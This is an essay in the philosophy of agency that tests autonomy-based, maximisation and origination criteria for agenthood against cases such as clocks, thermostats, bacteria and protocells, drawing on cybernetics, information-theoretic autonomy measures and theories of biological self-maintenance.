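# What Makes a System an Agent: Autonomy, Rational Maximisation and the Origination of Action

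## What a criterion for agenthood has to do

An agent is a system that acts, rather than one to which things merely happen. Philosophers, biologists, economists and computer scientists all use the word, and they agree on many cases. People and dogs are agents, most would say bacteria are too, and companies and some computer programs count if the term is stretched a little. Rocks and clocks are not agents. It is much harder to say why. A bacterium and a clock are both physical mechanisms that move in orderly ways, and a physicist could in principle describe either without using the word "agent". If this distinction reflects a real difference, there should be some condition that the bacterium meets and the clock does not. Such a condition would be a criterion for agenthood.

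Ordinary usage doesn't supply a criterion for agenthood, because people use the word "agent" in very different senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a very broad sense in which agency is nearly everywhere, because any two things that enter into a causal relationship act on each other, as acid acts on metal. Philosophers usually mean something narrower, the performance of intentional actions. Neither sense matches how people actually sort agents from non-agents. The broad sense counts a rolling rock as an agent, while the narrow one probably excludes a bacterium if, as is commonly assumed, intentions are mental representations.

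Computer scientists have tried stipulation instead. David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* defines an agent as something that acts in an environment, and its examples include a person, a dog, a worm, the wind, gravity and a lamp. A further term, "purposive agent", is then needed to distinguish agents that have preferences, and Poole and Mackworth regard it as a modelling assumption whether a dog is one. In 1996, Franklin and Graesser's *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?* reviewed ten definitions then current among builders of software agents and found no general agreement. Franklin and Graesser suspected that each definition, including their own, had grown out of the examples its author had in mind. Their suspicion is fair, and it explains why collecting more definitions doesn't help.

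### Agents, actions and mere behaviour

Behaviour is the weakest of the notions involved. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defines it as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, noticed that on this definition a static object, such as a boulder in a stream, behaves so long as other things move around it. This is odd but harmless, provided we don't mistake behaviour for action.

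An action is something a system does, rather than something that happens to it or in it. A person who trips and falls downstairs behaves, in the weak sense, but does not act, whereas a stuntman who throws himself down the same stairs does both. So even the clearest agents often behave without acting. They are agents because they have the capacity to act, which they need not always be exercising.

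Two other senses of "agent" cause confusion if they are mixed with the basic one. A moral agent is one whom others can properly hold responsible. Dogs and toddlers act without being responsible in that way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished persons from other agents on the ground that only persons reflect on and care about their own motives. In law and commerce, an agent is someone who acts in place of another with permission, as an estate agent does for a seller. Franklin and Graesser point out that this sense depends on the basic one, since whoever acts in place of another acts. The moral sense depends on it too. Both senses add a requirement to acting without defining what acting is, so a criterion for agenthood can leave them aside.

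### Getting the cases right, and explaining them

A condition is necessary for agenthood if every agent meets it, and sufficient if everything that meets it is an agent. Having some effect on the surroundings is plausibly necessary but clearly not sufficient, since a rolling rock has effects. Being able to give reasons for one's actions is plausibly sufficient but not necessary, unless we deny that dogs are agents. A criterion offered as both necessary and sufficient can fail by admitting a clear non-agent (a false positive) or by excluding a clear agent (a false negative).

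Both failures are easy to find. The textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, among the works that Franklin and Graesser survey, counts as an agent anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Treat input as perception and output as action, Franklin and Graesser reply, and every program is an agent, the monthly payroll program included. (Russell and Norvig might not mind. They offer the notion as "a tool for analyzing systems", with no ambition to divide the world in two.)

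A criterion can also produce false negatives by demanding too much. On the standard theory in philosophy, which goes back to Donald Davidson, something is an intentional action when the right beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Davidson also thought that such attitudes require language, which would leave humans as the only agents of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the theory looks too demanding for simple organisms if it is meant to cover all agency, though it may still be a good account of one central kind. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, traces the difficulty to philosophers' use of human intentional action as their model, which makes it hard to give a positive account of anything more elementary.

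But only clear cases count as counterexamples. Franklin and Graesser themselves define an autonomous agent as a system that belongs to an environment and, over a period of time, both senses and acts on it. The system must be pursuing "its own agenda", and what it does now must make a difference to what it senses later. This definition excludes the payroll program, whose output normally doesn't affect its later input and which runs once and then waits to be called again, but it includes the thermostat. Franklin and Graesser accepted this result, remarking that strange things sometimes happen at the extremes. They are entitled to accept it because a thermostat, unlike a rock, is not a clear non-agent, though their opponents are equally entitled to find the result unattractive.

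Besides sorting the cases correctly, a good criterion should explain agenthood without presupposing the notions of action or goal, or a near synonym of either. "An agent is something that acts" sorts every case correctly but doesn't explain what makes something an agent. Franklin and Graesser's definition has a milder form of the same problem. It relies on "acts" and "its own agenda", so someone who wonders whether a thermostat has its own agenda can't use the definition to find out. This requirement is demanding, and it is the one that writers on the subject most often fail to meet, because the words "action" and "goal" come so naturally when describing anything that looks alive.

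### Three criteria

The autonomy criterion makes a system an agent if neither its surroundings nor a controller fixes its states and outputs. A stronger version, which Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde built into their definition of agency, requires the system to produce and maintain its own organisation. Much of the criterion's appeal comes from puppets and remote-controlled cars. When the car turns left, the person with the handset is acting and the car is not, and the obvious explanation is that somebody else controls the car's movements.

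According to the maximisation criterion, a system is an agent if it chooses the option with the highest expected value, given its information and its valuation function, which assigns higher numbers to better outcomes. The criterion is attractive partly because it is precise, since decision theorists have worked out the mathematics in detail, and partly because it helps predict behaviour. An observer who knows what a chess player wants and knows can predict a good deal about the next move without knowing what is going on in the player's brain. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is the strategy of predicting a system in this way, by treating it as a rational holder of beliefs and desires.

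The origination criterion requires an agent to be the source of its actions, not merely one of their causes. It is the closest of the three criteria to the everyday contrast between doing something and having it happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports wide agreement that agency involves the agent initiating action, but none on what initiation consists in.

All three sentences contain words that may fail the explanatory demand because they may already assume an agent. "Controller", "chooses" and "actions" each need a definition that does not assume one, and much depends on whether anyone can provide it.

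### Seven test cases

Seven cases between them put pressure on every criterion:

- A rock rolling downhill is a clear non-agent. It does, however, reliably end up at the bottom, so a criterion that treats any dependable end state as a goal will admit it.
- A clock is another clear non-agent, and an awkward one for the autonomy criterion, because it runs on stored energy and takes very little notice of its surroundings.
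- A thermostat responds to its surroundings and corrects them. People disagree about it, and this is what makes it useful.
- A bacterium swimming towards food is an agent by most people's lights, though its steering mechanism is simple. Unlike the thermostat it also feeds, repairs and reproduces itself.
- A gliding bird is a clear agent that is not powering its own flight.
- A trained game-playing program that no longer learns picks strong moves in positions nobody has shown it. Yet its parameters stay fixed, and the program and the position together settle the reply (apart from any built-in randomness).
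- A person is the clearest agent there is, and also has parents, an upbringing and a nervous system, all of which did their causal work before the action.

The bird is on the list because of the 1943 paper. Rosenblueth and colleagues called behaviour active when the object is itself the source of the output energy, and passive when the energy comes directly from the input or stays outside the object throughout. Their example of an object controlling energy that remains external to it is a bird's soaring flight. The distinction is sound physics, but it would fail as a test of agenthood because it classes the bird's soaring as passive even though the bird steers. A criterion for agenthood needs to be about what directs the energy rather than where it comes from.

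### How a thermostat works

A simple heating thermostat has a sensor, such as a strip of two bonded metals that bends as it warms; a set point, the temperature someone has dialled in; and a switch that turns a heater on or off. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, described a version with a two-degree band. If the set point is 20 degrees, the switch turns the heat on when the room falls to 19 and off when it reaches 21, and does nothing in between.

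On a cold evening the heater is off at first, and the room cools past 20 degrees. At 19 the bending strip closes the switch, and the heater comes on and warms the room. At 21 the switch opens, the room begins to cool, and the cycle repeats. The sensor reading alone doesn't determine whether the heater is on, because the device also carries one bit of memory about its past. At 20 degrees the heater may be on or off, depending on whether the room last reached 19 or 21.

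Engineers call this loop feedback. The heater changes the temperature of the room, the temperature moves the sensor, and the sensor controls the heater. The feedback is negative because the effect opposes the change that triggered it. Swapping the contacts on the switch, so that warmth turns the heater on, makes the feedback positive and drives the room towards one temperature extreme or the other. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of Gary Cziko's book *The Things We Do*, explains the same arrangement with the float valve in a toilet tank. The open valve lets in water, the water lifts the float, and the float shuts the valve, so the valve indirectly closes itself. Cziko calls this circular causality and contrasts it with the one-way pushing and pulling of ordinary objects.

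A human operator supplies the thermostat's set point, as Cziko says of such devices generally, and the thermostat cannot change it.

### From torpedoes to thermostats with beliefs

The modern argument over such devices began with the Second World War, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a machine to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The machine was not a success, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of negative feedback. Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth developed this idea into a classification of behaviour.

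Rosenblueth and colleagues called active behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, which they defined as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation in time or space with another object or event. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock does not, because its movement tends towards no final condition. They then proposed that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, meaning that signals from the goal must at some time direct the behaviour through the margin of error between the object's position and the goal's. They reserved "teleological" for purposeful behaviour in which such signals arrive while the behaviour is under way. A snake's strike at a frog is not teleological in this sense, because it is over before a correction could reach the muscles.

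This was a serious attempt to meet the explanatory demand. It defines "goal" in terms of signals and errors, without mentioning minds or requiring a future event to cause a present one. It also had some empirical support. A machine whose feedback has too little damping overshoots, corrects too hard and swings ever more widely. The same pattern appears in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more as it brings a glass of water to the mouth. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

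They never mention a thermostat, and whether one fits their scheme depends on where one draws its boundary. The box on the wall controls energy that stays in the furnace, outside the box, so by their definition its behaviour is passive, like the bird's, and their classification allows only active behaviour to be purposeful. If the heater counts as part of the object, the whole is active and could be purposeful. The example is older than their paper. Perry's *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* discussed the thermostat and the steam-engine governor in 1917, in connection with much the same thesis. Perry's own provisional definition was more demanding, since it defined purpose by an action's agreement with the agent's expectation.

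Taylor criticised nearly every part of the 1943 paper. He complained that its definition of a goal relies on "correlation", a word the paper never defines and which ordinarily means only that two things stand in some mutual relation. Most importantly, he doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. This doubt is reasonable in the case of the thermostat, because the householder wants a warm room and has set the dial to 20 degrees, and it isn't obvious that the device itself wants or aims at anything.

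Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor in the same October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science*, with *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They asked readers to imagine a car following a man along a road to run him down, and challenged them to say what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if sensors and mechanical controls replaced the driver. The example is effective against someone who denies that the two cars behave alike, but less so against Taylor, who could ask who built the controls and what for. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, judged that critics such as Taylor had mainly attacked the "black box" treatment of behaviour and the word "teleological", while both sides more or less took the concept of feedback for granted.

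McCarthy moved the argument from purposes to beliefs. He used a two-place predicate B(*s*, *p*), true when a machine in state *s* counts as believing the sentence *p*. He ascribed only three possible beliefs to a thermostat, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed no beliefs to it about the weather, or even about whether the heat is on. The thermostat doesn't understand the concept "too cold" either, since the structure of the sentence "the room is too cold" belongs to the language of the people describing the device. McCarthy admitted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and that he was defending the practice "partly as a provocation".

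McCarthy held that when we ascribe beliefs and goals to a machine, the ascription should be consistent, the beliefs should change sensibly with what the machine observes, and the behaviour should be what would achieve the goal if the beliefs were true. He also preferred the ascription with fewer beliefs when two accounted for the same behaviour, so stones that neither change nor behave get none. But a rolling rock does change and behave, and preferring fewer beliefs does not by itself stop someone from crediting it with the belief that it is too high up. McCarthy did not think complexity was the criterion either. In a note to *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, he remarks that it is hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to cars, even though they are more complex than thermostats.

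The philosopher John Searle was unimpressed by McCarthy's claim that his thermostat had beliefs. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he recalls asking what they were, reports the answer (too hot, too cold, just right) and professes to admire McCarthy's courage. But McCarthy had a use for these beliefs. When the upstairs of his house overheated, the household asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. The cause was a stuck valve, but the question helped to organise the search for it, which was enough for McCarthy to count the ascription as useful. His standard for legitimacy was different. The ascription had to express the same information about the machine as it expresses about a person. Ascribing the belief that a room is too cold expresses less about a thermostat,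 which can only close a switch, than about a person, who may put on a jumper, complain or go and stay with a friend.

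## Autonomy as independence from outside control

Nobody has to decide whether a thermostat has beliefs before asking what controls it. For a defender of the autonomy criterion, control is what matters, since an agent is a system whose behaviour nothing outside it fixes. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy*, a review of how researchers in artificial life and robotics use the word, file such views under "behavioural autonomy", because they concern how a system behaves rather than how it is organised. (Their other heading, constitutive autonomy, is for the stronger, self-producing kind.)

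The behavioural heading covers many uses of the word "autonomous". Some engineers apply it to any mobile robot, even a remotely controlled Mars explorer, which a defender of the criterion wants to exclude. Others reserve it for robots that carry their own power and computing on board, or that work without human intervention, supervision or instruction. Even a wound clock meets these conditions, and Froese and colleagues object that many artificial agents and all organisms meet them almost trivially.

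### Independence from what?

Part of the trouble is that "independent" is incomplete until one adds what the system is independent of, and different writers add different things.

In Russell and Norvig's textbook, autonomy also means independence from the designer. An agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on knowledge its designer built in rather than on its own percepts, meaning what its sensors deliver. The 1995 edition gives the example of a clock whose manufacturer somehow knew that the owner would fly to Australia on a certain date, and added a mechanism to move the hands by the right number of hours at the right moment. The clock would show the correct time, but the intelligence would seem to belong to the manufacturer. Their other example is a dung beetle that loses its ball of dung on the way to the nest but still goes through the motions of plugging the entrance with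 it. The beetle is still clearly an agent, so a lack of autonomy in this sense can't disqualify a system from being one. Russell and Norvig don't suggest that it does, and they treat autonomy as something an agent can have more or less of.

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, do use autonomy to define agents, and what they add is the stimulus. They think of an agent as a transition system, that is, a set of states together with rules for moving from one state to another. It must also meet three conditions:

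- It is interactive: it can respond to a stimulus by changing state.
- It is autonomous: it can change state without any stimulus.
- It is adaptable: it can change the transition rules by which it changes state.

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Floridi and Sanders hold that whether a system meets the conditions for agency depends on the level of abstraction, the set of observables chosen to describe it. None of the conditions mentions a mind. Floridi and Sanders see this as an advantage, since it allows even moral agents to lack free will and mental states.

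The two accounts of autonomy are nearly opposite. A clock that runs without responding to its surroundings is a good example of autonomy for Floridi and Sanders, but it has no autonomy for Russell and Norvig because it doesn't use percepts.

Franklin and Graesser's definition requires an agent to pursue its "own agenda" but doesn't mention autonomy. They explain that it doesn't need to, because whatever acts in pursuit of its own agenda selects its own actions and so acts autonomously. Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno's *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (1995) ties autonomy to goals more strictly. It defines an agent as an object with goals, which somebody else may have given it. An autonomous agent generates its own goals from motivations, or what Franklin and Graesser call drives. This distinction separates two kinds of agent and doesn't itself say what an agent is, but it is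 easy to turn into a criterion for agenthood by denying the word "agent" to anything whose goals all come from outside.

### Measuring independence

These definitions are all in words, and one precise enough to calculate with would help. In another paper called *Autonomy*, Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008) proposed a tentative measure after noticing that such measures were surprisingly rare for so basic a concept. The measure uses information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty that Claude Shannon developed for communication channels.

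The basic quantity is entropy. If a variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

in units called bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y. The mutual information between X and Y is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

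Let Sₙ be the state of the system at step n and Eₙ the state of its environment. Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, give the measure as

Aₘ = I(Sₙ₊₁ ; Sₙ | Eₙ, Eₙ₋₁, …, Eₙ₋ₘ).

This is the mutual information between the system's present state and its next state, for an observer who already knows the environment now and for the past m steps. It is equivalent to a difference between two uncertainties, which is how Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, writes it (with the steps numbered differently):

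Aₘ = H(Sₙ₊₁ | Eₙ, …, Eₙ₋ₘ) − H(Sₙ₊₁ | Sₙ, Eₙ, …, Eₙ₋ₘ).

Autonomy can be measured by how uncertain a system's next state is to an observer who knows only the history of its environment, and by how much of that uncertainty goes away when the observer learns the system's present state. A system scores highly if the environment's history doesn't determine its next state but its own present state does. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) calls the first condition non-heteronomy and the second self-determination.

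Bertschinger and colleagues meant the formula for cases where the system cannot influence its environment and the two do not combine to produce effects that neither would produce alone. For a system with full control over its environment, they recommend leaving the environment out and using the plain mutual information between Sₙ and Sₙ₊₁.

### A clock and a thermostat

For example, a clock could alternate between two states, tick and tock, whatever happens around it. The room is cold or warm at each step with equal probability, independently of the clock and of earlier steps. Over a long run the clock spends half its time in each state, so an observer who knows only the temperature has 1 bit of uncertainty about the clock's next state, while one who also knows its present state has none. The clock's score is the difference, 1 − 0 = 1 bit, which is the maximum for a two-state system.

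The score depends on calculating the probabilities as long-run frequencies, as Ingel and colleagues do. Someone who knew that the clock started on tick and how many steps had passed would have no uncertainty to begin with, so the score would be 0.

A thermostat without memory is on at the next step if the room is cold now and off if it is warm. Suppose its heater is disconnected, so that the switch has no effect on the room, as the measure requires. The temperature alone determines the next state, so the thermostat's own state has no uncertainty left to remove, and the score is 0 − 0 = 0. Reconnecting the heater wouldn't raise the score, because the temperature would still determine the next state.

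The same arithmetic, with m = 0, covers a few other two-state systems:

| System | Rule for its next state | Uncertainty given the surroundings | Uncertainty given the surroundings and its own state | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | The opposite of its present state | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Push-button lamp | Flips if someone presses the button, otherwise stays the same | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Thermostat with a two-degree band | Follows a low or high reading, otherwise stays the same | ½ | 0 | ½ |
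| Thermostat without memory | Follows the reading | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Soldier at drill | Raises the left or right arm as ordered | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch driven by radioactive decay | On or off at random | 1 | 1 | 0 |

McCarthy's thermostat, with its two-degree band, scores higher than the simple one because it has some memory. (Its score of half a bit assumes that successive readings are independent, with a middling reading half the time and low and high ones equally likely.) Bertschinger (2009), in a research summary again titled *Autonomy*, reports a close relationship between autonomy and memory, and the thermostat is an elementary case of it. But its advantage shrinks as the observer learns more of the room's history. The heater's state depends only on the last reading that was low or high, so the thermostat's memory is of its surroundings. Knowing one earlier reading therefore reduces the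 score to a quarter of a bit, and knowing two reduces it to an eighth. The clock still scores 1 bit however much of the room's history the observer knows.

So this measure gives the clock the highest possible rank, above both thermostats, even though a clock is clearly not an agent. I don't think the mathematics is at fault.

The formula reasonably captures the idea that nothing outside a system should determine what it does, and clocks meet that condition very well.

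A technical weakness of the measure is that it tracks correlation, not control. If a second clock in the room runs in step with the original, an observer who can see the second clock knows the original's next state. The original's score therefore drops from 1 bit to 0, although nothing has touched it. Albantakis warns that such values depend on the environment in which one evaluates a system and are not intrinsic to it. Bertschinger and colleagues offer a causal version for cases where one knows how the parts interact. Intervening on the second clock would not change the original, so a causal analysis correctly treats the original as independent of it and again ranks the original highest.

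They also concede that they took the line between system and environment for granted. In *The Information Theory of Individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) try to find that line by looking for groups of measurements that carry information from the past into the future. This may well help a biologist decide whether an ant or its colony is the individual, but it won't rule out the clock, which carries information about its past into its future perfectly.

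### The atom and the soldier

An atom of uranium-238 may sit unchanged for billions of years and then decay. Nothing in its surroundings triggers the decay, and nobody controls it. If independence from outside control were enough to make something an agent, the atom would be one, so the criterion as worded gives a false positive.

The information-theoretic measure handles this case better. The randomly driven switch in the table is as unpredictable from its surroundings as the clock, but its present state doesn't help predict its next one, so it scores 0. (A single atom also scores 0 in the long run, because it decays once and then stays decayed.) Requiring self-determination as well as non-heteronomy therefore excludes noise, but it doesn't exclude the clock, which has both.

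Measuring agency by independence from outside control fails in the opposite way for a soldier at drill. When the sergeant shouts "left", the soldier raises the left arm. During the drill, orders determine the soldier's movements as completely as temperature determines what the thermostat does, so the two get the same score. Yet the soldier is plainly acting, because raising an arm on command is different from having someone else lift it.

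A defender of the criterion will say that the soldier could disobey. This is true, and it suggests that we should consider how the soldier would behave across a wide range of circumstances, including outrageous orders. Across that range, the orders don't fully determine what the soldier does. But a thermostat can also fail to follow the temperature if its contacts stick, and we don't want to count that as a refusal. To separate the two cases, the defender has to say that disobeying is something the soldier would do, whereas the sticking would merely happen to the thermostat, but this is the distinction the criterion was supposed to explain.

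### Adding responsiveness

The obvious fix is to require that an agent also respond to its surroundings, while staying independent of them to some degree. Floridi and Sanders's interactivity condition adds this requirement, and it excludes the clock, at least when the description leaves out how heat and knocks affect real clocks.

The measure does not exclude the push-button lamp. The lamp responds to every press, yet it scores a full bit because an observer who knows only whether someone is pressing the button can't tell whether the lamp will be on or off. The button and the lamp's present state together determine its next state, but neither gives any information alone when presses come at random half the time. Bertschinger and colleagues call such interactions synergetic and admit that these remain a problem even for the causal version, since the effect can't be attributed to the system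 or the environment alone. Ingel and colleagues split the score into a part that comes from the system's state by itself and a part that comes from the combination of that state and the environment. The clock's bit comes entirely from its own state, while the lamp's comes entirely from the combination.

That split would let us rate the lamp as less autonomous, but the lamp also shows that a system can be independent in the measure's sense without being free from a controller. Its state can't be predicted from the presses alone, yet anyone who can see the lamp can put it in whichever state they like. A controller usually watches what is being controlled, as the driver of a remote-controlled car does, so a system can depend heavily on its own state and still do exactly what somebody else wants.

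### Adding adaptability

Floridi and Sanders's remaining condition, adaptability, looks more promising, since lamps and clocks don't learn. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a reply to Floridi and Sanders, argues that when an artificial agent runs on a table of instructions it cannot modify, the designer bears full responsibility for what it does. Someone might argue similarly that learning matters for agenthood, because a system with fixed rules only carries out its designer's actions.

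But requiring adaptability excludes too much. A person who had lost every capacity to learn could still get up, fill the kettle and make tea. Their rules of behaviour would no longer change, but making tea would still be an action. The game-playing program that has stopped learning is a less clear case, but it would be strange if it stopped being an agent when its training ended, even though it went on playing the same moves. The information-theoretic measure does not take learning into account. Ingel and colleagues applied it to programs that learn by trial and error, but they had to stop the learning before each measurement to keep the transition probabilities constant.

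Adaptability also excludes too little. Floridi and Sanders discuss a swinging pendulum, which appears autonomous, but neither interactive nor adaptable, if the description leaves out gravity and air resistance. They write that the pendulum becomes adaptive if the description includes air resistance, and interactive if it also includes the whistling sound the pendulum makes in the air. Unless these additions remove its autonomy, which they don't suggest, the pendulum then meets all three conditions.

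The uranium atom may do so too. It can decay without a stimulus, and it can respond to a stimulus by absorbing a passing neutron. It then becomes uranium-239, whose half-life is about 23 minutes instead of four and a half billion years, so the rule by which it changes state has changed. One could reply that the rules of physics stayed the same and only the atom's state changed. But Floridi and Sanders point out that the same can be said of a learning program, because once its code is revealed, it turns out to be following fixed rules and not adapting. They accept this and conclude that such a program is an agent under one description and not under another. A more natural reply is that the neutron changed the atom, whereas a learner changes itself. That may be right, but "changes itself" describes something an agent does, so it needs explaining as much as "acts" did.

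### Whose agenda?

Franklin and Graesser's definition excludes the clock and the atom more simply, because neither senses anything in pursuit of an agenda. The thermostat does, if we interpret "agenda" loosely, and they place it at the low end of their scale, with one or two senses, a single action and an "absurdly simple control structure". They also define agenthood relative to an environment, so a robot with only visual sensors is not an agent in the dark. By the same reasoning, a thermostat stops being an agent when somebody disconnects the heater, because its output no longer affects what it senses later.

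This reverses the ranking that the measure of independence gave. The thermostat ranks above the clock because it affects its surroundings and they affect it. Accepting the thermostat as a minimal agent is therefore reasonable, but that choice depends on the agenda and the word "own", not on independence.

Franklin and Graesser consider an agent whose single drive is to do whatever George says. It consults George, then does as he said. They count it as autonomous, though a borderline case, because both consulting and obeying serve its own drive. The same reasoning correctly counts a soldier who obeys a sergeant at drill as autonomous, since the soldier obeys out of loyalty, fear of punishment, or a wish to get the drill over with. Luck and d'Inverno can say much the same, because the soldier adopts the sergeant's goal from motivations that the sergeant did not supply.

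It is less clear what makes a drive one's own. Franklin and Graesser allow drives that evolved and drives that a designer built in, so a drive doesn't have to originate with the agent. If it did, people wouldn't be autonomous either, since nobody chooses to be hungry. But if a built-in drive counts as one's own, then so does the thermostat's drive to bring the room to the temperature on the dial, and the householder who turns the dial has only the same role as George.

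A remote-controlled car can then have a drive to go wherever the handset directs it. It senses radio signals and moves in response, and its movements affect the signals it receives next because the driver is watching. Franklin and Graesser could object that George's follower asks for instructions while the car just waits for them. But an engineer could easily make the car request a new instruction every second, and the person with the handset would still be driving it.

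## Autonomy as self-maintenance and purposes of one's own

The car in that example has a drive to go where the handset sends it, but it is hard to believe that the drive is the car's own, and the car's behaviour alone doesn't explain why. Some authors conclude that the explanation lies in how a system continues to exist, not in how it behaves. Unlike a car, which remains a car when nobody drives it, a bacterium soon falls apart if its metabolism stops. They think the bacterium has something of its own to pursue because it exists only through its own activity.

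A system has constitutive autonomy if it produces and maintains its own organisation. In *Autonomy*, Froese and colleagues trace the idea to the theoretical biology of the 1970s, when Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described living things as autopoietic, or self-producing. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that make components. These components keep regenerating the network and mark it off from its surroundings as a unit. In a cell, for example, metabolism makes the membrane, which keeps the chemicals of metabolism from drifting apart.

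In *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (1979), Varela dropped the requirement of physical production. He required only that an autonomous system's processes depend on one another and together form a recognisable unit, so social and artificial systems can also qualify. Frank (2026), in *Does AI Have The Wrong Logic For Life?*, presents the book as a contrast between the "logics" of control and autonomy. Someone using the logic of control asks from outside, as an engineer would, what a thing consists of and how its parts interact. Frank himself counts every living thing as an autonomous agent because living things create and maintain themselves.

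Froese and colleagues object that behavioural autonomy is too easy to achieve. They consider constitutive autonomy more precisely defined, but object that hardly anything except an organism meets the definition. They propose keeping both as dimensions of a single concept, though it is unclear whether the constitutive dimension comes in degrees. Varela thought that a system is either autopoietic or not.

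### Three conditions and a protocell

The most careful attempt to turn constitutive autonomy into a criterion for agenthood comes from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*. They begin with a description that they expect nobody to dispute, that an agent is a system doing something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in an environment. From this they extract three conditions, each necessary and together sufficient:

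- Individuality: the system defines its own identity and so distinguishes itself from its surroundings.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is, at least at times, the active source of its interaction with those surroundings. (Barandiaran and colleagues word this loosely enough to include a gliding bird.)
- Normativity: the system regulates the interaction according to norms that it generates itself.

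They apply the conditions to five cases:

| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent in this interaction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

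The tremor comes entirely from within the person, so a test of independence would count it as evidence of agency. Yet we don't regard a tremor as something the person does. Barandiaran and colleagues explain that this is because the movement isn't governed by any norm of the person's. The kitten's case is the opposite, because being warm is good for the kitten but its mother provides the warmth.

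The model case for this account of agency is a protocell, a minimal cell that origin-of-life researchers simulate and try to make. Its chemical reactions build and repair one another's ingredients, as well as a membrane that holds the reactions together. This gives the protocell individuality. The reactions continue only within certain limits, so some internal concentrations keep the protocell going and others stop it, which is supposed to give it norms. If nothing prevents it, water may flow in through the membrane until the protocell bursts. A protocell shows interactional asymmetry when it pumps ions out against their natural flow, changing the exchange with its surroundings in its own favour.

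Barandiaran and colleagues then remove the chemistry and keep the organisation. In slightly condensed form, a system S is an agent for a particular coupling C with an environment E if and only if:

1. S is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, so that any of them would tend to run down on its own;
2. E consists of the outside processes that can affect S and that S affects, and S depends on conditions that depend in turn on E;
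3. S changes the constraints on C, and these changes help to maintain some of the processes that constitute S.

None of these clauses refers to action, choice or goals. This is an important improvement on the definitions of behavioural autonomy, which kept reintroducing such words to handle hard cases. The definition also correctly excludes the clock, because its gears don't make one another and don't deteriorate faster when separated. It excludes the thermostat and the push-button lamp for the same reason.

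### Does the observer need an observer?

The individuality condition is unusual because most definitions assume there is an object that could be an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that an observer can draw a boundary around anything. A table, pen, paper, computer and lamp make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. Even the parts of a clock, which hold together mechanically, belong to it "as a clock" only for people who want to tell the time.

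Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that an agent has to define its own boundary. If a system were an individual only because an observer had drawn a boundary round it, the observer, who is also an agent and so must be an individual, would need another observer to draw theirs. That observer would need another in turn, and the series would never explain where boundaries come from. Barandiaran and colleagues quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that an artefact's identity depends on the people who assign it, while an organism's identity is "owned by, not loaned to its subject".

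The regress argument succeeds against the view that all boundaries come from observers, but it doesn't show that every agent must draw its own. A single self-bounded observer is enough to stop the regress, and that observer could set the boundaries of any number of robots. Jonas's remark about artefacts describes this kind of case. Anyone who wants to deny that these robots are agents needs a further reason why a boundary set by an observer isn't enough.

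Some boundaries also seem to exist without anyone drawing them. A boulder was distinct from the stream around it long before there were observers. Barandiaran and colleagues could answer that the boulder's edge is only where the rock stops, and that nothing in the stream is relevant to the boulder as food is relevant to a bacterium. This is a good answer, but relevance is a matter of norms, so the answer relies on the normativity condition instead of the individuality condition.

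Self-maintenance also does not always determine a single boundary for the agent. A beaver repairs its dam, and the dam maintains the pond that protects the beaver, which raises the question of whether the dam is part of the beaver. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open whether features of the environment that continually depend on an agent belong to it. They also concede that the modeller often chooses what to treat as a change in the coupling and what to treat as part of it. This helps critics who think all such conditions depend on how someone describes the system.

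### From staying alive to having norms

The account of autonomy as self-maintenance has to explain how a purely physical system can get things wrong. A bacterium seems to do so when it swims away from food, whereas a planet can't fail to follow the law of gravity.

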